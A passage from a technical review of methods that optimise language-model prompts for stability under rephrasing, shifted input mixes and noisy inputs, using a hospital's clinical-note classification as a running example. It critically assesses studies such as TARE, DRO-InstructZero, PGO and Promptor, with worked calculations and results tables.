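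However, the 12,000 instructions are for different tasks, so the relationship may only show that models handle easy tasks both well and consistently. It doesn't show which of two prompts for the same task will be more stable. Part of the relationship also comes from how the mean and standard deviation are calculated. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 20, the low score reduces the mean from 90 to 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 20.

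The link also looks weak outside the extremes. Xie and colleagues split the instructions at the median of each measure. If quality and stability were unrelated, about 3,000 of the 12,000 instructions would have above-median quality and below-median variation. The actual number was 3,247. A minority of instructions with very poor and erratic results may therefore account for much of the fit.

Their second experiment is more relevant to choosing a prompt, because it changed the instructions and measured the effect. A program added specialist terms and explicit directions, such as asking for a step-by-step derivation. These are the judge's scores on 2,000 samples per type of task:

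| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Calculation | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Scores became steadier on all six types of task, but quality fell on the two whose scores had varied least to begin with. If the line of best fit described the effect of changing a prompt, creative writing would have gained about five points, but it lost six. Xie and colleagues suggest that the added directions ruled out some unusual but good responses. They consider the loss acceptable in health, where they value predictability, although they report no separate measure of how often the answers contained invented facts.

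These edits also added detail to the task. In one example, a request for a Python function to sort a list became a request for a function that sorts a list using QuickSort. Outputs naturally agree more when the prompt specifies the method, just as the physician's rule about honeycombing settles an ambiguity in the hospital's task. When the added detail is what the user wants, a prompt can become more stable without losing accuracy.

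### Older evidence from examples and model weights

*On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compares individual predictions instead of prompts. It tests two small models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, on ten classification datasets, with a few worked examples in each prompt. It records how often each prediction changes when the instruction or the order of the examples is changed.

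Predictions that changed more often were less likely to be right. The average correlation between sensitivity and accuracy ranged from −0.28 to −0.40, depending on the model and the kind of change. Across datasets, it ranged from almost zero to −0.82. Chen, Zhao and colleagues stress that they did not establish a cause for the correlation.

A hospital could use this finding to decide which notes a physician should review. SenSel, a similar method from the same researchers, abstains when small changes to the prompt alter the prediction. It was better at deciding when to abstain than a method based on the model's confidence. A prompt with fewer flips won't necessarily be more accurate overall, though, because the difficult notes may stay difficult under every prompt.

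Kolbeinsson and colleagues found a weaker link between stability and confidence. With MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, answers that stayed the same after rephrasing tended to have a larger gap between the probabilities of the top two labels. The correlation was only 0.20 (p = 0.056), so a confident answer may still change.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Flatness-Aware Prompt Selection Improves Accuracy and Sample Efficiency*, did compare prompts for the same task, but they changed the model's weights instead of the wording. They call a prompt flat if small random changes to the weights have little effect on the model's predictions. Their selection rule was to minimise:

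estimated loss + α × sensitivity to weight changes

The researchers estimated the loss from measures that need no labels and used a few labelled examples to set α, the weight of the second term. They tested 20 human-written instructions for each of six classification tasks on four sizes of GPT-2.

Flatness measures how well a prompt's performance resists changes to the model's weights. Adding it to an existing measure of sensitivity to wording led to prompts that were 9% more accurate, though flatness alone was a poor guide to accuracy. On a news classification task, the combined measures also chose better prompts than validation accuracy did when there were fewer than about 500 labelled examples. A stability term can therefore improve accuracy on new examples by adding information when a small validation set is unreliable. However, these results come from GPT-2, a very old model, and a prompt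 that resists weight changes does not necessarily resist rephrasing.

Shen and colleagues also tried to show mathematically that choosing a prompt with low sensitivity to wording partly means choosing one with low error. Their equation relates sensitivity to error using a term for the reworded prompts' errors, but the main text adds this term and the appendix subtracts it. Neither version holds in general. The inequality above does, but a prompt can satisfy it with no flips and many errors.

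### A search that rewards accuracy and stability

The clinical study by Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested the trade-off directly by running searches with and without a reward for stability. In simplified notation, the objective was:

J = a × accuracy − b × flip rate

The accuracy-only searches used a = 1 and b = 0. The joint searches used a = b = 0.5, so one percentage point of accuracy counted as much as one point of flip rate. Each round had five steps:

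1. Run the current prompt on the examples and measure its accuracy.
2. Have a language model write three rephrasings, run them on the same examples and calculate the flip rate.
3. Collect the examples that the prompt got wrong and those whose answers changed under rephrasing.
4. Show these examples and the scores to the optimiser model, which writes new candidates.
5. Score the candidates by J, and replace the current prompt only if one of them does better.

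The search stopped after a fixed number of rounds or after several rounds without improvement. With 50 examples, measuring both accuracy and flip rate takes 200 calls to the target model per prompt, four times as many as measuring accuracy alone.

Two of the study's three tasks came from MedAlign, a collection of instructions that clinicians wrote about patients' records. In the applicability task, the model classified whether the record contained enough information to carry out an instruction. In the correctness task, it judged whether another model's response was right. In the third task, it chose which of six labels described the subtype of multiple sclerosis (MS) recorded in a note.

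Each setting had three searches with different random seeds, and each task used one fixed set of 50 examples. The table gives the average final results of the accuracy-only and joint searches, with J calculated at equal weights for both.

| Task | Model | Accuracy: accuracy-only → joint | Flip rate: accuracy-only → joint | J: accuracy-only → joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% → 78.7% | 7.8% → 4.7% | 0.375 → 0.370 |
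| Applicability | Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3% → 52.7% | 30.9% → 3.6% | 0.162 → 0.246 |
| Applicability | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% → 64.7% | 24.9% → 24.2% | 0.202 → 0.203 |
| Correctness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% → 65.3% | 8.9% → 1.8% | 0.296 → 0.318 |
| Correctness | Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7% → 57.3% | 22.9% → 16.9% | 0.189 → 0.202 |
| Correctness | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% → 53.3% | 45.3% → 26.2% | 0.064 → 0.136 |
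| MS subtype | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% → 84.0% | 7.3% → 8.2% | 0.380 → 0.379 |
| MS subtype | Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7% → 68.0% | 22.0% → 19.6% | 0.274 → 0.242 |
| MS subtype | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% → 88.0% | 17.1% → 15.6% | 0.351 → 0.362 |

Across the nine model-task pairs, the joint search lowered the flip rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. Two pairs, Llama on applicability and GPT-OSS on correctness, account for 70% of the total fall in flip rate. In the other seven, the flip rate fell by an average of 2.8 points and accuracy by 2.6. If the two measures are weighted equally, the trade looks good on average across all nine pairs but close to even across those seven.

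The evidence that the stability term makes prompts more stable is stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy. If the term had no effect and each pair were an independent coin toss, the flip rate would fall in at least eight of nine pairs about 2% of the time, and accuracy would fall in at least seven about 9% of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide because the pairs share tasks and models, so they aren't independent.

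In three pairs, the joint search ended with a lower J, its own objective, than the accuracy-only search. The clearest case was Llama on MS subtype, where the joint search lost 8.7 points of accuracy and reduced the flip rate by only 2.4 points, a net loss when the two are weighted equally. That loss was not necessary for stability, since the accuracy-only search found prompts with a better balance of the two.

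In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) examined how much results vary from one search to the next, which he also calls stability. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, increasing the number of candidates per round from three to five raised average accuracy from 39.3% to 55.6%, but it also raised the standard deviation between searches from 4.7 to 17.5 points. This is weak evidence of a general trade-off because only three searches used five candidates and the unoptimised starting prompt scored higher, at 62.4%. Variation between searches also doesn't measure how rephrasing a finished prompt affects its results.

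Kolbeinsson and colleagues do not describe a separate test set or any rephrasings reserved for a final check. Their results appear to come from the same 50 examples that guided the search. MedAlign's creators released it only for testing. Kolbeinsson and colleagues say they did not use it for tuning, but their search chose prompts by their scores on MedAlign examples and showed failures to the optimiser model.

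Selection noise may therefore exaggerate both the joint search's gain in stability and its loss of accuracy, because it inflates measured accuracy most in the accuracy-only search and lowers measured flip rates only in the joint search. Both differences could shrink on new examples and new rephrasings. The researchers acknowledge that their rephrasings may not represent the edits that hospitals and vendors make.

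### When always answering yes wins

Adding accuracy to the objective does not guarantee that the search will prefer a useful prompt. Suppose the hospital has ten examples and the right answer is yes for six of them. One prompt has 80% accuracy and a flip rate of 30%. Another makes the model answer yes every time, however anyone rephrases it. At equal weights:

- Useful prompt: J = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25
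- Constant answer: J = 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.30

The search would choose the constant answer, even though that answer never identifies a patient without the disease. Changing the weights can prevent this. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, both prompts score 0.36, so any greater weight on accuracy favours the useful prompt.

More generally, if m is the share of examples with the most common right answer, a constant answer wins when:

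b × flip rate > a × (accuracy − m)

This is a particular danger when most examples have the same answer. If 90 of 100 notes do not mention the disease, a prompt that always answers no is 90% accurate and never flips. If accuracy and flip rate are weighted equally, a prompt with 95% accuracy would score lower than this useless one if its flip rate were above 5%.

The clinical study's objective had this weakness. The applicability and correctness tasks each have two answers, so a prompt that always gives the more common one gets at least 50% accuracy and a J of at least 0.25. Four of the six joint results on these tasks had a J below 0.25. A more thorough search for a high J could therefore have made those prompts worse.

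Llama's results on applicability come closest to what a constant answer would produce. Its flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, and its accuracy from 63.3% to 52.7%. The lower accuracy is consistent with 26, 26 and 27 correct answers out of 50 in the three searches. However, a model that read every record and made the same mistakes under each wording could produce similar results. Kolbeinsson and colleagues do not report how often the model gave each answer, so the study does not establish that the prompt led the model to give a constant answer. The other three prompts with a J below 0.25 still had flip rates of 17% to 26%, so their answers were not constant.

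Models can favour one answer without being told to. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-J and GPT-Neo tended to favour a particular label whatever the prompt, which made their predictions look stable. When the researchers corrected for this bias, measured sensitivity roughly doubled. Switching to another human-written instruction for the same task then changed 43% of GPT-J's predictions and 50% of GPT-Neo's, although some of those instructions differed slightly in meaning.

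The hospital can check for this problem by counting how often each candidate produces yes and no, and by measuring accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease. A prompt that always produces the same answer would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other.

### Ways to protect accuracy

The hospital could set an accuracy floor and choose the prompt with the lowest flip rate among those that meet it. In the ten-example case, a floor of 75% would exclude the constant answer, which has 60% accuracy. The floor has to be higher than the share of the most common answer. If 90% of notes are negative, a constant answer of "negative" would meet a 75% floor. Measuring accuracy separately on positive and negative notes and averaging the two avoids this problem, because a constant answer to a yes/no question always scores 50%.

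Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, developed GENSEC, a method for finding the best prompt under this kind of rule. It tests a set of candidates over several rounds. After each round, it ranks the prompts that seem to meet the minimum by their main score and places the others below them, ranked by how close they came to the minimum. It then drops the lowest-ranked prompts and uses the remaining budget to test the rest.

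Li and colleagues tested GENSEC on two sets of news articles, using one measure of summary quality and one of brevity. Its choices achieved over 80% of the best possible score on one set and over 90% on the other, compared with 20–50% for the simpler methods. They did not test flip rate, but the same procedure could require a minimum accuracy and maximize stability.

An accuracy floor is less reliable when a good prompt only just exceeds it. A prompt with a true accuracy of 80% would score below a 75% floor on 50 notes about 19% of the time by chance. Under Li and colleagues' error guarantee, the search may need four times as many tests if the best prompt clears the floor by half as much.

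Another option is to keep a Pareto front and let someone choose from it. GEPA builds its front from scores on individual examples, but a front can also compare accuracy with flip rate. Consider these three prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 0% |

None of the three prompts dominates another by being at least as good on both measures, so all three belong on the front. Prompt 2 beats prompt 1 only if b is more than two-thirds of a, and it beats prompt 3 only if b is less than two-fifths of a. No choice of weights in J meets both conditions, so a search with this weighted sum would never return prompt 2, even if the hospital considered it the best compromise.

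*Pareto Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces ParetoPrompt, a method for finding such compromises. It trains a small language model to write prompts and compares them in pairs. When one prompt dominates the other, training makes the model more likely to produce the dominant one. When neither dominates, training discourages a strong preference for either, so the model keeps exploring different compromises.

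The researchers judged each method by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that its prompts match or beat. On film reviews, where the objectives were accuracy and the grammatical quality of the prompt, ParetoPrompt reached 83.0, compared with 76.5 for a search that added the two scores. On another sentiment dataset, a search that directly rewarded hypervolume scored slightly higher than ParetoPrompt (36.2 against 35.3). Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) had also found, in *MORL-Prompt*, that directly increasing hypervolume balances several objectives well, while maximising the average of the objectives may not.

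These experiments used small, old models and did not measure flip rate. ParetoPrompt also needed about three million calls for a two-class task with prompts of only five tokens, which would be expensive with a commercial model. A Pareto front also keeps the constant answer unless the search finds a more accurate prompt with no flips, so someone still has to rule that answer out, for instance with an accuracy floor.

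A third approach is to give credit only for stable correct answers, meaning those that are right under the original prompt and all its rephrasings. This addresses a flaw in J, which penalises a flip even when the rephrasing corrects a mistake. Suppose the prompt with 80% accuracy has three rephrasings that all give the same answers as one another. Its 30% flip rate could come about in two ways:

- The rephrasings get three of the original's eight right answers wrong and correct neither of its mistakes. Their accuracy is 50%, and five of the ten answers are right under every wording.
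- The rephrasings get one of the eight wrong and correct both mistakes. Their accuracy is 90%, and seven answers are right under every wording.

J is 0.25 in both cases. Counting stable correct answers gives 0.5 in the first case, 0.7 in the second, and 0.6 for the constant answer. The new objective can therefore distinguish a prompt whose rephrasings work well from one whose rephrasings do not.

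Counting only the notes a prompt gets right under every wording can also be too strict. Candidate F from the earlier example is right on nine of ten notes, and its four wordings average 75% accuracy. But only four notes have the right answer under all four wordings, while always answering yes would be right on five, so the strict count would rank the constant answer above F. Adding more rephrasings can lower F's count but never raise it. A hospital using this measure would still need to check accuracy on positive and negative notes separately.

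### Promptor and repeated runs

Promptor sets a minimum for stability instead of accuracy. Chen, Yu and colleagues built it for multi-agent systems, in which one language model plans a task and others carry out its parts. It measures semantic stability by comparing repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, so its results do not show what happens when someone rephrases the prompt.

The system writes a prompt for each part of the task, with four components: the agent's role, the requirements, relevant knowledge and the context from earlier steps. It runs each prompt several times and calculates its semantic stability. If the value is below a set threshold, a reviewer model decides which component is causing the variation and rewrites it. This repeats until the prompt reaches the threshold. Unlike J, this rule doesn't reward stability beyond the threshold, so it puts less pressure on the system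 to sacrifice accuracy for more stability.

Chen, Yu and colleagues justify the threshold with a bound on how far the system's result may stray from what the planner intended. They represent each agent's output as a number xᵢ and write wᵢ for its weight in the final result. If the outputs are independent, their bound is:

P(deviation ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp( −ε² / (2 · Σᵢ wᵢ² Var(xᵢ)) )

Less variation lowers the bound on the probability of a large deviation. For example, halving every variance lowers a bound of 27% to about 4%. But the proof assumes that each agent's outputs are centred on the result the planner intended, so it doesn't cover an agent that misunderstands its instructions in the same way every time. The planner's intention may also be wrong, which the researchers treat as a separate source of error.

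To test whether stability predicts success, they ran 2,000 prompts from the system six times each. Semantic stability correlated with the success rate (0.73). It was the most useful of six measures in a statistical model predicting success, ahead of mutual information and ratings of clarity. As in the study by Xie and colleagues, however, differences in task difficulty could explain part of the correlation. A model is likely to give similar and correct outputs when asked to count the rows in a file, and more varied and less reliable ones when asked to plan an analysis.

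The researchers also removed or replaced parts of Promptor and tested each version with GPT-4o on 50 programming tasks, repeating every task five times.

| Version | Code ran | Code was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98% | 91% |
| Without the reviewer | 97% | 77% |
| With word probabilities instead of semantic stability | 97% | 83% |
| Without the component that refines the division into subtasks | 92% | 78% |
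| Without the component that updates the plan | 73% | 60% |

Removing the reviewer lowered correctness by 14 points, although almost as many programs still ran. This is the best evidence that Promptor's revisions improve accuracy as well as consistency. Replacing semantic stability with a measure based on word probabilities lowered correctness by eight points, or four of the 50 tasks. How the system measures stability may therefore matter, but the sample is small.

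When a subtask fails, the reviewer also looks for missing requirements and adds them to the prompt. This makes its contribution harder to interpret, because removing it takes away both the stability check and a way of correcting known failures. Chen, Yu and colleagues did not include a control that kept the reviewer but triggered rewrites at random, which would help separate the value of the stability score from the value of extra attempts.

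Promptor's overall results do not suggest that its stability threshold greatly reduces accuracy. On the full programming benchmark it scored 0.94, close to the 0.95 of EvoMAC, a system specialised for programming. On data analysis it scored 0.88, behind the 0.95 of another system, Data Interpreter. These systems differ in many ways besides stability, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of stability. The threshold also does not test correctness, so a prompt that produces the same mistake every time could pass.

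## What happens when the search optimises for the worst case?

A worst-case search judges each prompt by the change that hurts it most. The joint objective in the clinical study used an average flip rate, so two harmless rephrasings could offset one that ruined the answers. A worst-case objective uses only the lowest score:

p̂ = argmax over p of [ min over c ∈ S of accuracy(p, c) ]

S is the set of changes the designer wants to guard against, and c is one of them. The changes are rephrasings of the prompt in TARE, different mixes of examples in DRO-InstructZero, and noisy versions of the inputs in PGO.

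### TARE: repairing the worst rephrasing

TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving) is the search that Wan and colleagues built to reduce textual sharpness. It adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a way of training neural networks that favours weights whose near neighbours also perform well. One step works as follows:

1. A generator model writes three rephrasings of the current prompt. Its instructions ask for small changes that keep the meaning but might perform worse.
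2. The target model runs each rephrasing on three training examples, and the search picks the one with the most errors.
3. The optimiser model receives the current prompt, the worst rephrasing, both scores and written feedback on the worst rephrasing's results. It writes one new candidate.
4. The generator writes three fresh rephrasings of the current prompt and three of the candidate. The search keeps the prompt whose worst rephrasing makes fewer errors on the same three examples.
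5. The search runs the old and new worst rephrasings on a separate validation set. It accepts the change only if the new one does better by a set margin.

In the hospital example, candidate F got nine of ten notes right, and its worst rephrasing, F2, got six. The optimiser model would read F2's mistakes and write a new prompt, G. Suppose G gets eight notes right and its worst rephrasing gets seven. TARE would rank G above F, although F's exact wording is more accurate than G's.

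With three examples per step, the rephrasings often tie, so the search has to choose one when none is worst. If every wording is 90% accurate, the chance that all three rephrasings get all three examples right is between 39% and 73%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Wan and colleagues print a sample request to the optimiser model in which the original prompt and its rephrasing have identical scores on all three examples. The validation check in step 5 uses at least 100 examples, so it is much less noisy than the choice in step 2.

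The rephrasing in that sample also omits the original's instruction to think step by step, so it changes the prompt's content as well as its wording. Only the generator's instructions keep the rephrasings close in meaning, and the generator is also told to write versions that might fail. The worst rephrasing may therefore be one that changes the task, and the optimiser model may then repair a fault that no careful rewording would have caused.

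The worst-case test also adds to the cost. With K rephrasings in step 1, M candidates, K̃ fresh rephrasings of each prompt and b examples, Wan and colleagues count this many calls to the target model per step:

calls = (K + (M + 1) · K̃) · b

Their settings give (3 + 2 · 3) · 3 = 27 calls per step, or 324 over the 12 steps of a search, excluding the validation check. If the search reuses the score of the previous worst rephrasing, the check adds about 1,300 calls with 100 validation examples and 3,900 with 300. A whole search would then take roughly 1,600 or 4,200 calls, plus several calls per step to the generator and optimiser models.

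### ATARE: changing some parts more than others

ATARE, the adaptive version, divides a prompt into constraints, method and style. In the hospital's prompt, "answer yes or no" would be a constraint, "read the note step by step" would be method and "you are a helpful assistant" would be style. Each part j has a weight wⱼ, which is high if the part is fragile, and the chance of editing it is proportional to:

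(1 / wⱼ)^β, with β at least 1

If the weights are 0.6 for constraints, 0.3 for method and 0.1 for style, and β is 1, ATARE would direct 11% of its edits to constraints, 22% to method and 67% to style.

In the first version, from September 2025, Wan and colleagues calculate the weights from the target model's errors. If rewording the output format causes many errors, its weight rises. The ICLR 2026 version replaces this calculation with a fixed order of three tiers, in which constraints are the most sensitive and style the least. The prompts printed in both versions also instruct a model to sort the text into these tiers. As these prompts describe it, ATARE uses a preset order of which parts are fragile and does not learn it from the target model.

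ATARE also makes the smallest changes to the parts of a prompt most likely to break. Its generator may swap "only" for "just" in a format rule, whereas it may invent a whole new persona. If a colleague rewrites "Answer yes or no" as "Finish with a one-word verdict, yes or no", the new prompt could fall outside the range of edits ATARE tested. Restricting the edits this way makes optimisation easier, but it may exclude those a hospital should worry about most.

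### Higher accuracy, but no test of rephrasings

Wan and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K and three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems that were difficult for earlier models. These three tasks were counting objects, working out when someone was free and tracking five objects as people swap them. The five target models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as generator and optimiser, so there were ten comparisons per task. The table shows the gain in accuracy over TextGrad, in percentage points.

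| Task | TARE: average gain | TARE: range | ATARE: average gain | ATARE: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.5 | 4.1 | 1.3 to 11.6 |
| Finding a free time | 1.9 | 0.3 to 6.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 to 7.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 4.1 | 0 to 10.0 | 6.7 | 0 to 14.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 0 to 2.6 | 1.0 | 0 to 2.6 |

Each method beat TextGrad in 36 of 40 comparisons and tied in the other four. The largest gain was for Llama 3 8B on shuffled objects, where TextGrad scored 64.5% and ATARE scored 78.5%. On GSM8K, the same model scored 81.8% with every method, including a fixed chain-of-thought prompt, which suggests that every search kept the starting prompt. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks had 100 test questions each, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about three points. Many of the individual gains are smaller than that, but their consistent direction is harder to attribute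 to chance.

All these figures measure the final prompt in its exact wording. Wan and colleagues conclude that their prompts preserve accuracy under paraphrasing, but they don't report the accuracy of rephrased final prompts in the main results or the appendices. The experiment therefore supports the claim that TARE finds more accurate prompts than TextGrad, but does not show whether those prompts are more stable. Testing this directly would require rephrasing the final prompts from both methods and running every version on the same test questions.

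Extra testing could explain some of the gain in accuracy. Every method had 12 steps and 36 training examples, but TARE made 27 calls per step before validation. Running one prompt on a batch takes three. Accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B fell when Wan and colleagues removed the search for bad rephrasings, the specialised optimiser or the robust validation check. That suggests each part helps, but removing a stage of testing also removes its calls. A control that used the same number of calls to test the unchanged prompt on more examples would separate the two explanations.

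Taking the worst of several rephrasings may also matter less than testing any rephrasing at all. Wan and colleagues varied the number of rephrasings in either step 1 or step 4 from one to eight, keeping the other at three. With only one rephrasing, a step has no worst case to select, yet accuracy was only slightly lower than with three. Beyond three, accuracy levelled off. A few rephrasings may be enough, or the sampled ones may have been too similar to include seriously damaging wordings.

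### The worst mix of examples

Distribution shift calls for a different worst case, because the prompt stays the same while the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the hospital has two prompts, X and Y, and tests them on notes from its lung clinic and its emergency department:

| Prompt | Lung clinic | Emergency department | Equal mix | 70% emergency notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 60% | 75% | 69% |
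| Y | 76% | 70% | 73% | 71.8% |

An ordinary search on an equal mix would choose X. Y overtakes it once emergency notes make up more than 58% of the total.

Distributionally robust optimisation allows the mix to vary within limits and scores each prompt on the worst mix inside them:

p̂ = argmax over p of [ min over Q ∈ U of the average score of p on Q ]

U is called the ambiguity set, and Q is one possible mix. The choice between X and Y depends on how much change the designer allows for. If emergency notes can make up between 45% and 55% of the total, X is better, with a worst score of 73.5% against 72.7% for Y. If their share can range from 30% to 70%, Y is better, with a worst score of 71.8% against 69% for X. Reweighting the existing groups can't represent a new one, such as notes that follow a template neither department uses.

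Generalised Prompt Optimisation, a 2023 framework, handles distribution shift by adding unlabelled examples from the new group to the search, so it requires knowing in advance which group the prompt will face. An ambiguity set requires no such examples, but it protects only against mixes of the groups already present.

*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) applies the worst-case idea to InstructZero, an existing optimiser that searches over lists of ten numbers instead of directly over words. An open model, Vicuna, turns each list and five worked examples into an instruction, which ChatGPT then follows on 20 validation examples. A statistical model uses the scores so far to predict a score μ, with uncertainty σ, for any untried list. The search favours lists with a high μ + βσ, which gives uncertain options a bonus, as ProTeGi's bandit rule does.

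Li's version handles two tasks at a time. In each round, it calculates μ + βσ for each task and finds the task weights that give the lowest combined value. It then looks for the lists that do best under those weights. Each round tries 25 lists, so scoring them on 20 examples from each task takes 1,000 calls to ChatGPT. Li does not give the number of rounds.

The algorithm differs from the stated objective in two important ways. First, it shifts weight between tasks, not between groups of examples within a task. For the hospital, the search might give more weight to a question about smoking than to the one about lung disease, but it wouldn't shift weight from clinic notes to emergency notes. Second, the algorithm returns the instruction with the best ordinary validation score. On an equal mix of notes, it would return X even if the worst-case search had found Y.

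Li also defines the ambiguity set in two ways. The theory uses Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far one mix is from another, while the experiments use Wasserstein distance, with a radius of 0.1. If two groups start with equal weight, that radius lets one group's weight rise to about 72% under Kullback-Leibler divergence, or to 60% under Wasserstein distance if the groups are one unit apart. Y would beat X by 3.3 points at the 72% limit but by only 0.4 at the 60% limit.

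Across 32 tasks, average accuracy rose from 71.9% with InstructZero to 75.6% with Li's method. Accuracy went up on 18 tasks, stayed the same on eight and went down on six. Translation from English into German, French and Spanish improved by an average of 11 points. But a worst-case method should mainly raise the lowest scores, and these results show almost the reverse:

| Group of tasks | InstructZero | DRO-InstructZero |
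|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks where InstructZero scored below 50% | 34.0% | 34.4% |
| The other 24 tasks | 84.6% | 89.3% |
| Lowest score on any task | 15% | 15% |

Nearly all the improvement came from tasks that InstructZero already handled fairly well. The method may have helped for some other reason, such as exploring different instructions. With only 20 validation examples per task, selection noise could also explain some of the differences.

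The evidence on distribution shift is very thin. Li claims in the abstract that accuracy on rewriting sentences in a formal style rose from 61.3% to between 85% and 90%, but the full results show a rise from 63% to 68%. The table comparing ordinary with shifted test data is mostly blank, and Li does not explain how the shifted data differ.

### Noise in the inputs

The remaining worst case concerns input perturbations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, introduced a benchmark of such changes, PertBench, and an optimiser meant to resist them, PGO. PertBench covers text summarisation, text simplification and six classification datasets. It has nine types of input perturbation in two classes:

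| Class | Types of change |
|---|---|
| P1, surface noise | Typos, altered letters, extra characters, a meaningless username |
| P2, rewording | Synonyms, deleted filler words, added neutral words, paraphrased sentences, altered sentence structure |

A language model wrote the noisy texts, with instructions to keep the meaning but make the target model perform badly. But extra characters did not hurt performance on any of the three kinds of task, and typos raised SARI, a text-simplification score, from 38.1 to 47.6. SARI depends on how the output differs from the input, so correcting a typo may count as a simplification. Shi and colleagues suggest instead that noise makes the model concentrate on the main meaning. They left the harmless types of noise out of the search.

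PGO runs for five rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. A model adds noise to five examples for P1, or three for P2. For P1 it puts every kind of noise into the same text. For P2 it makes a separate version for each kind, because several rewordings together might change the meaning.
2. The model compares each noisy text with the original and summarises the differences.
3. It rewrites the prompt to deal with those differences, and then rephrases the result to produce more candidates.
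4. The search scores the candidates on noisy examples and keeps the best one.

For the hospital, step 2 might report misspellings and stray usernames. Step 3 could then add "Ignore spelling mistakes and text that has nothing to do with the patient" to the prompt.

PGO has a worst-case element, because its noise is meant to do harm. But its objective adds up the losses for the different types of noise, so it doesn't optimise for the worst type. Suppose one prompt scores 90%, 90% and 60% on three types, and another scores 78% on all three. The totals are 240 and 234, so PGO would choose the first prompt, while a true worst-case search would choose the second.

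The main tests used GPT-3.5. The table averages the scores for the two classes of noise. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the classification column averages accuracy over all six datasets. "PGO without noise" keeps the repeated rewriting but leaves out the noisy texts.

| Source of the prompt | Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | Simplification (SARI) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
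| Written by people | 15.0 | 36.6 | 72.9% |
| Data augmentation | 11.8 | 44.6 | 72.2% |
| EvoPrompt | 17.4 | 45.6 | 50.0% |
| PGO without noise | 18.2 | 45.5 | 70.7% |
| PGO | 21.6 | 46.8 | 74.3% |

Data augmentation is the simplest way to prepare a prompt for noise. Shi and colleagues gave the optimiser model all the noisy texts as training examples and asked it to write a prompt. They conclude that the resulting prompts lacked robustness on all three tasks and did worse than unoptimised prompts. Their scores clearly support this only for summarisation. On simplification, augmentation beat the human-written prompt by eight points, and on classification it was less than one point behind. The summarisation prompt it produced, "How can you summarize that with better performance?", barely describes the task, so the failure may be due more to a weak optimiser model than to augmentation itself.

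EvoPrompt's low classification score has little to do with noise. On TREC, which has six categories of questions, its accuracy was about 1.5%, far below guessing. Its prompt never listed the categories. Shi and colleagues attribute this to EvoPrompt's use of a small model, Alpaca-7B, to develop its classification prompts. Without TREC and another dataset on which EvoPrompt scored about 10%, PGO's lead shrinks from 24 points to 15.

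The comparison with PGO's own noise-free version is more informative, because both versions use the same rewriting process. Using noisy texts added 3.4 points on summarisation, 1.3 on simplification and 3.6 on classification. Appending a plain warning about the noise to the original prompt was less effective than PGO. On GPT-4o-mini, PGO beat the warning in five of six classification comparisons and tied in the other.

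### Was the noise in the test new?

The main tests used the same types of noise as the search. A prompt that tells the model to ignore misspellings will do well on misspelled texts, even if it does poorly on types of noise that the search didn't include.

Shi and colleagues checked this only on summarisation, by testing prompts from the P1 search on P2 noise and prompts from the P2 search on P1 noise. ROUGE-1 changed from 21.25 to 21.35 in one comparison and from 21.90 to 21.26 in the other, so the prompts worked almost equally well on the type of noise they had not been optimised for.

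PGO's winning prompts may simply describe a short news summary better than the human-written prompt did, which would help on any version of the article. One was an instruction to identify the text's "main idea or central theme", and the other was to determine its "primary focus or central message". These mean nearly the same thing, and neither prompt mentions noise. The human-written prompt was a question about how to rephrase the text "in a few words". Shi and colleagues also found that PGO's prompts had the best or nearly the best results on clean inputs.

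The column headings are probably wrong in a table that compares results without and with perturbation on three classification datasets. The PGO figures in its "without" column are identical to those that two other tables give for P1 noise. If the columns really show the two classes of noise, the table doesn't measure how much accuracy drops from clean inputs to noisy ones. PGO scored between 0.5 and 3 points higher than the human-written prompt in those six comparisons, but its prompts could be better on all inputs rather than more robust to noise.

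Shi and colleagues report PGO's usage in tokens instead of calls. It used about 26,000 tokens for surface noise on a set of film reviews and just over a million for rewording on news summaries. EvoPrompt needed at least 4.2 million on the film reviews. If one short review and its prompt take about 100 tokens, 26,000 tokens cover roughly 260 calls. That takes little compute, but it also means PGO chose between its prompts with very little data.

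### Can a formula replace the search for bad inputs?

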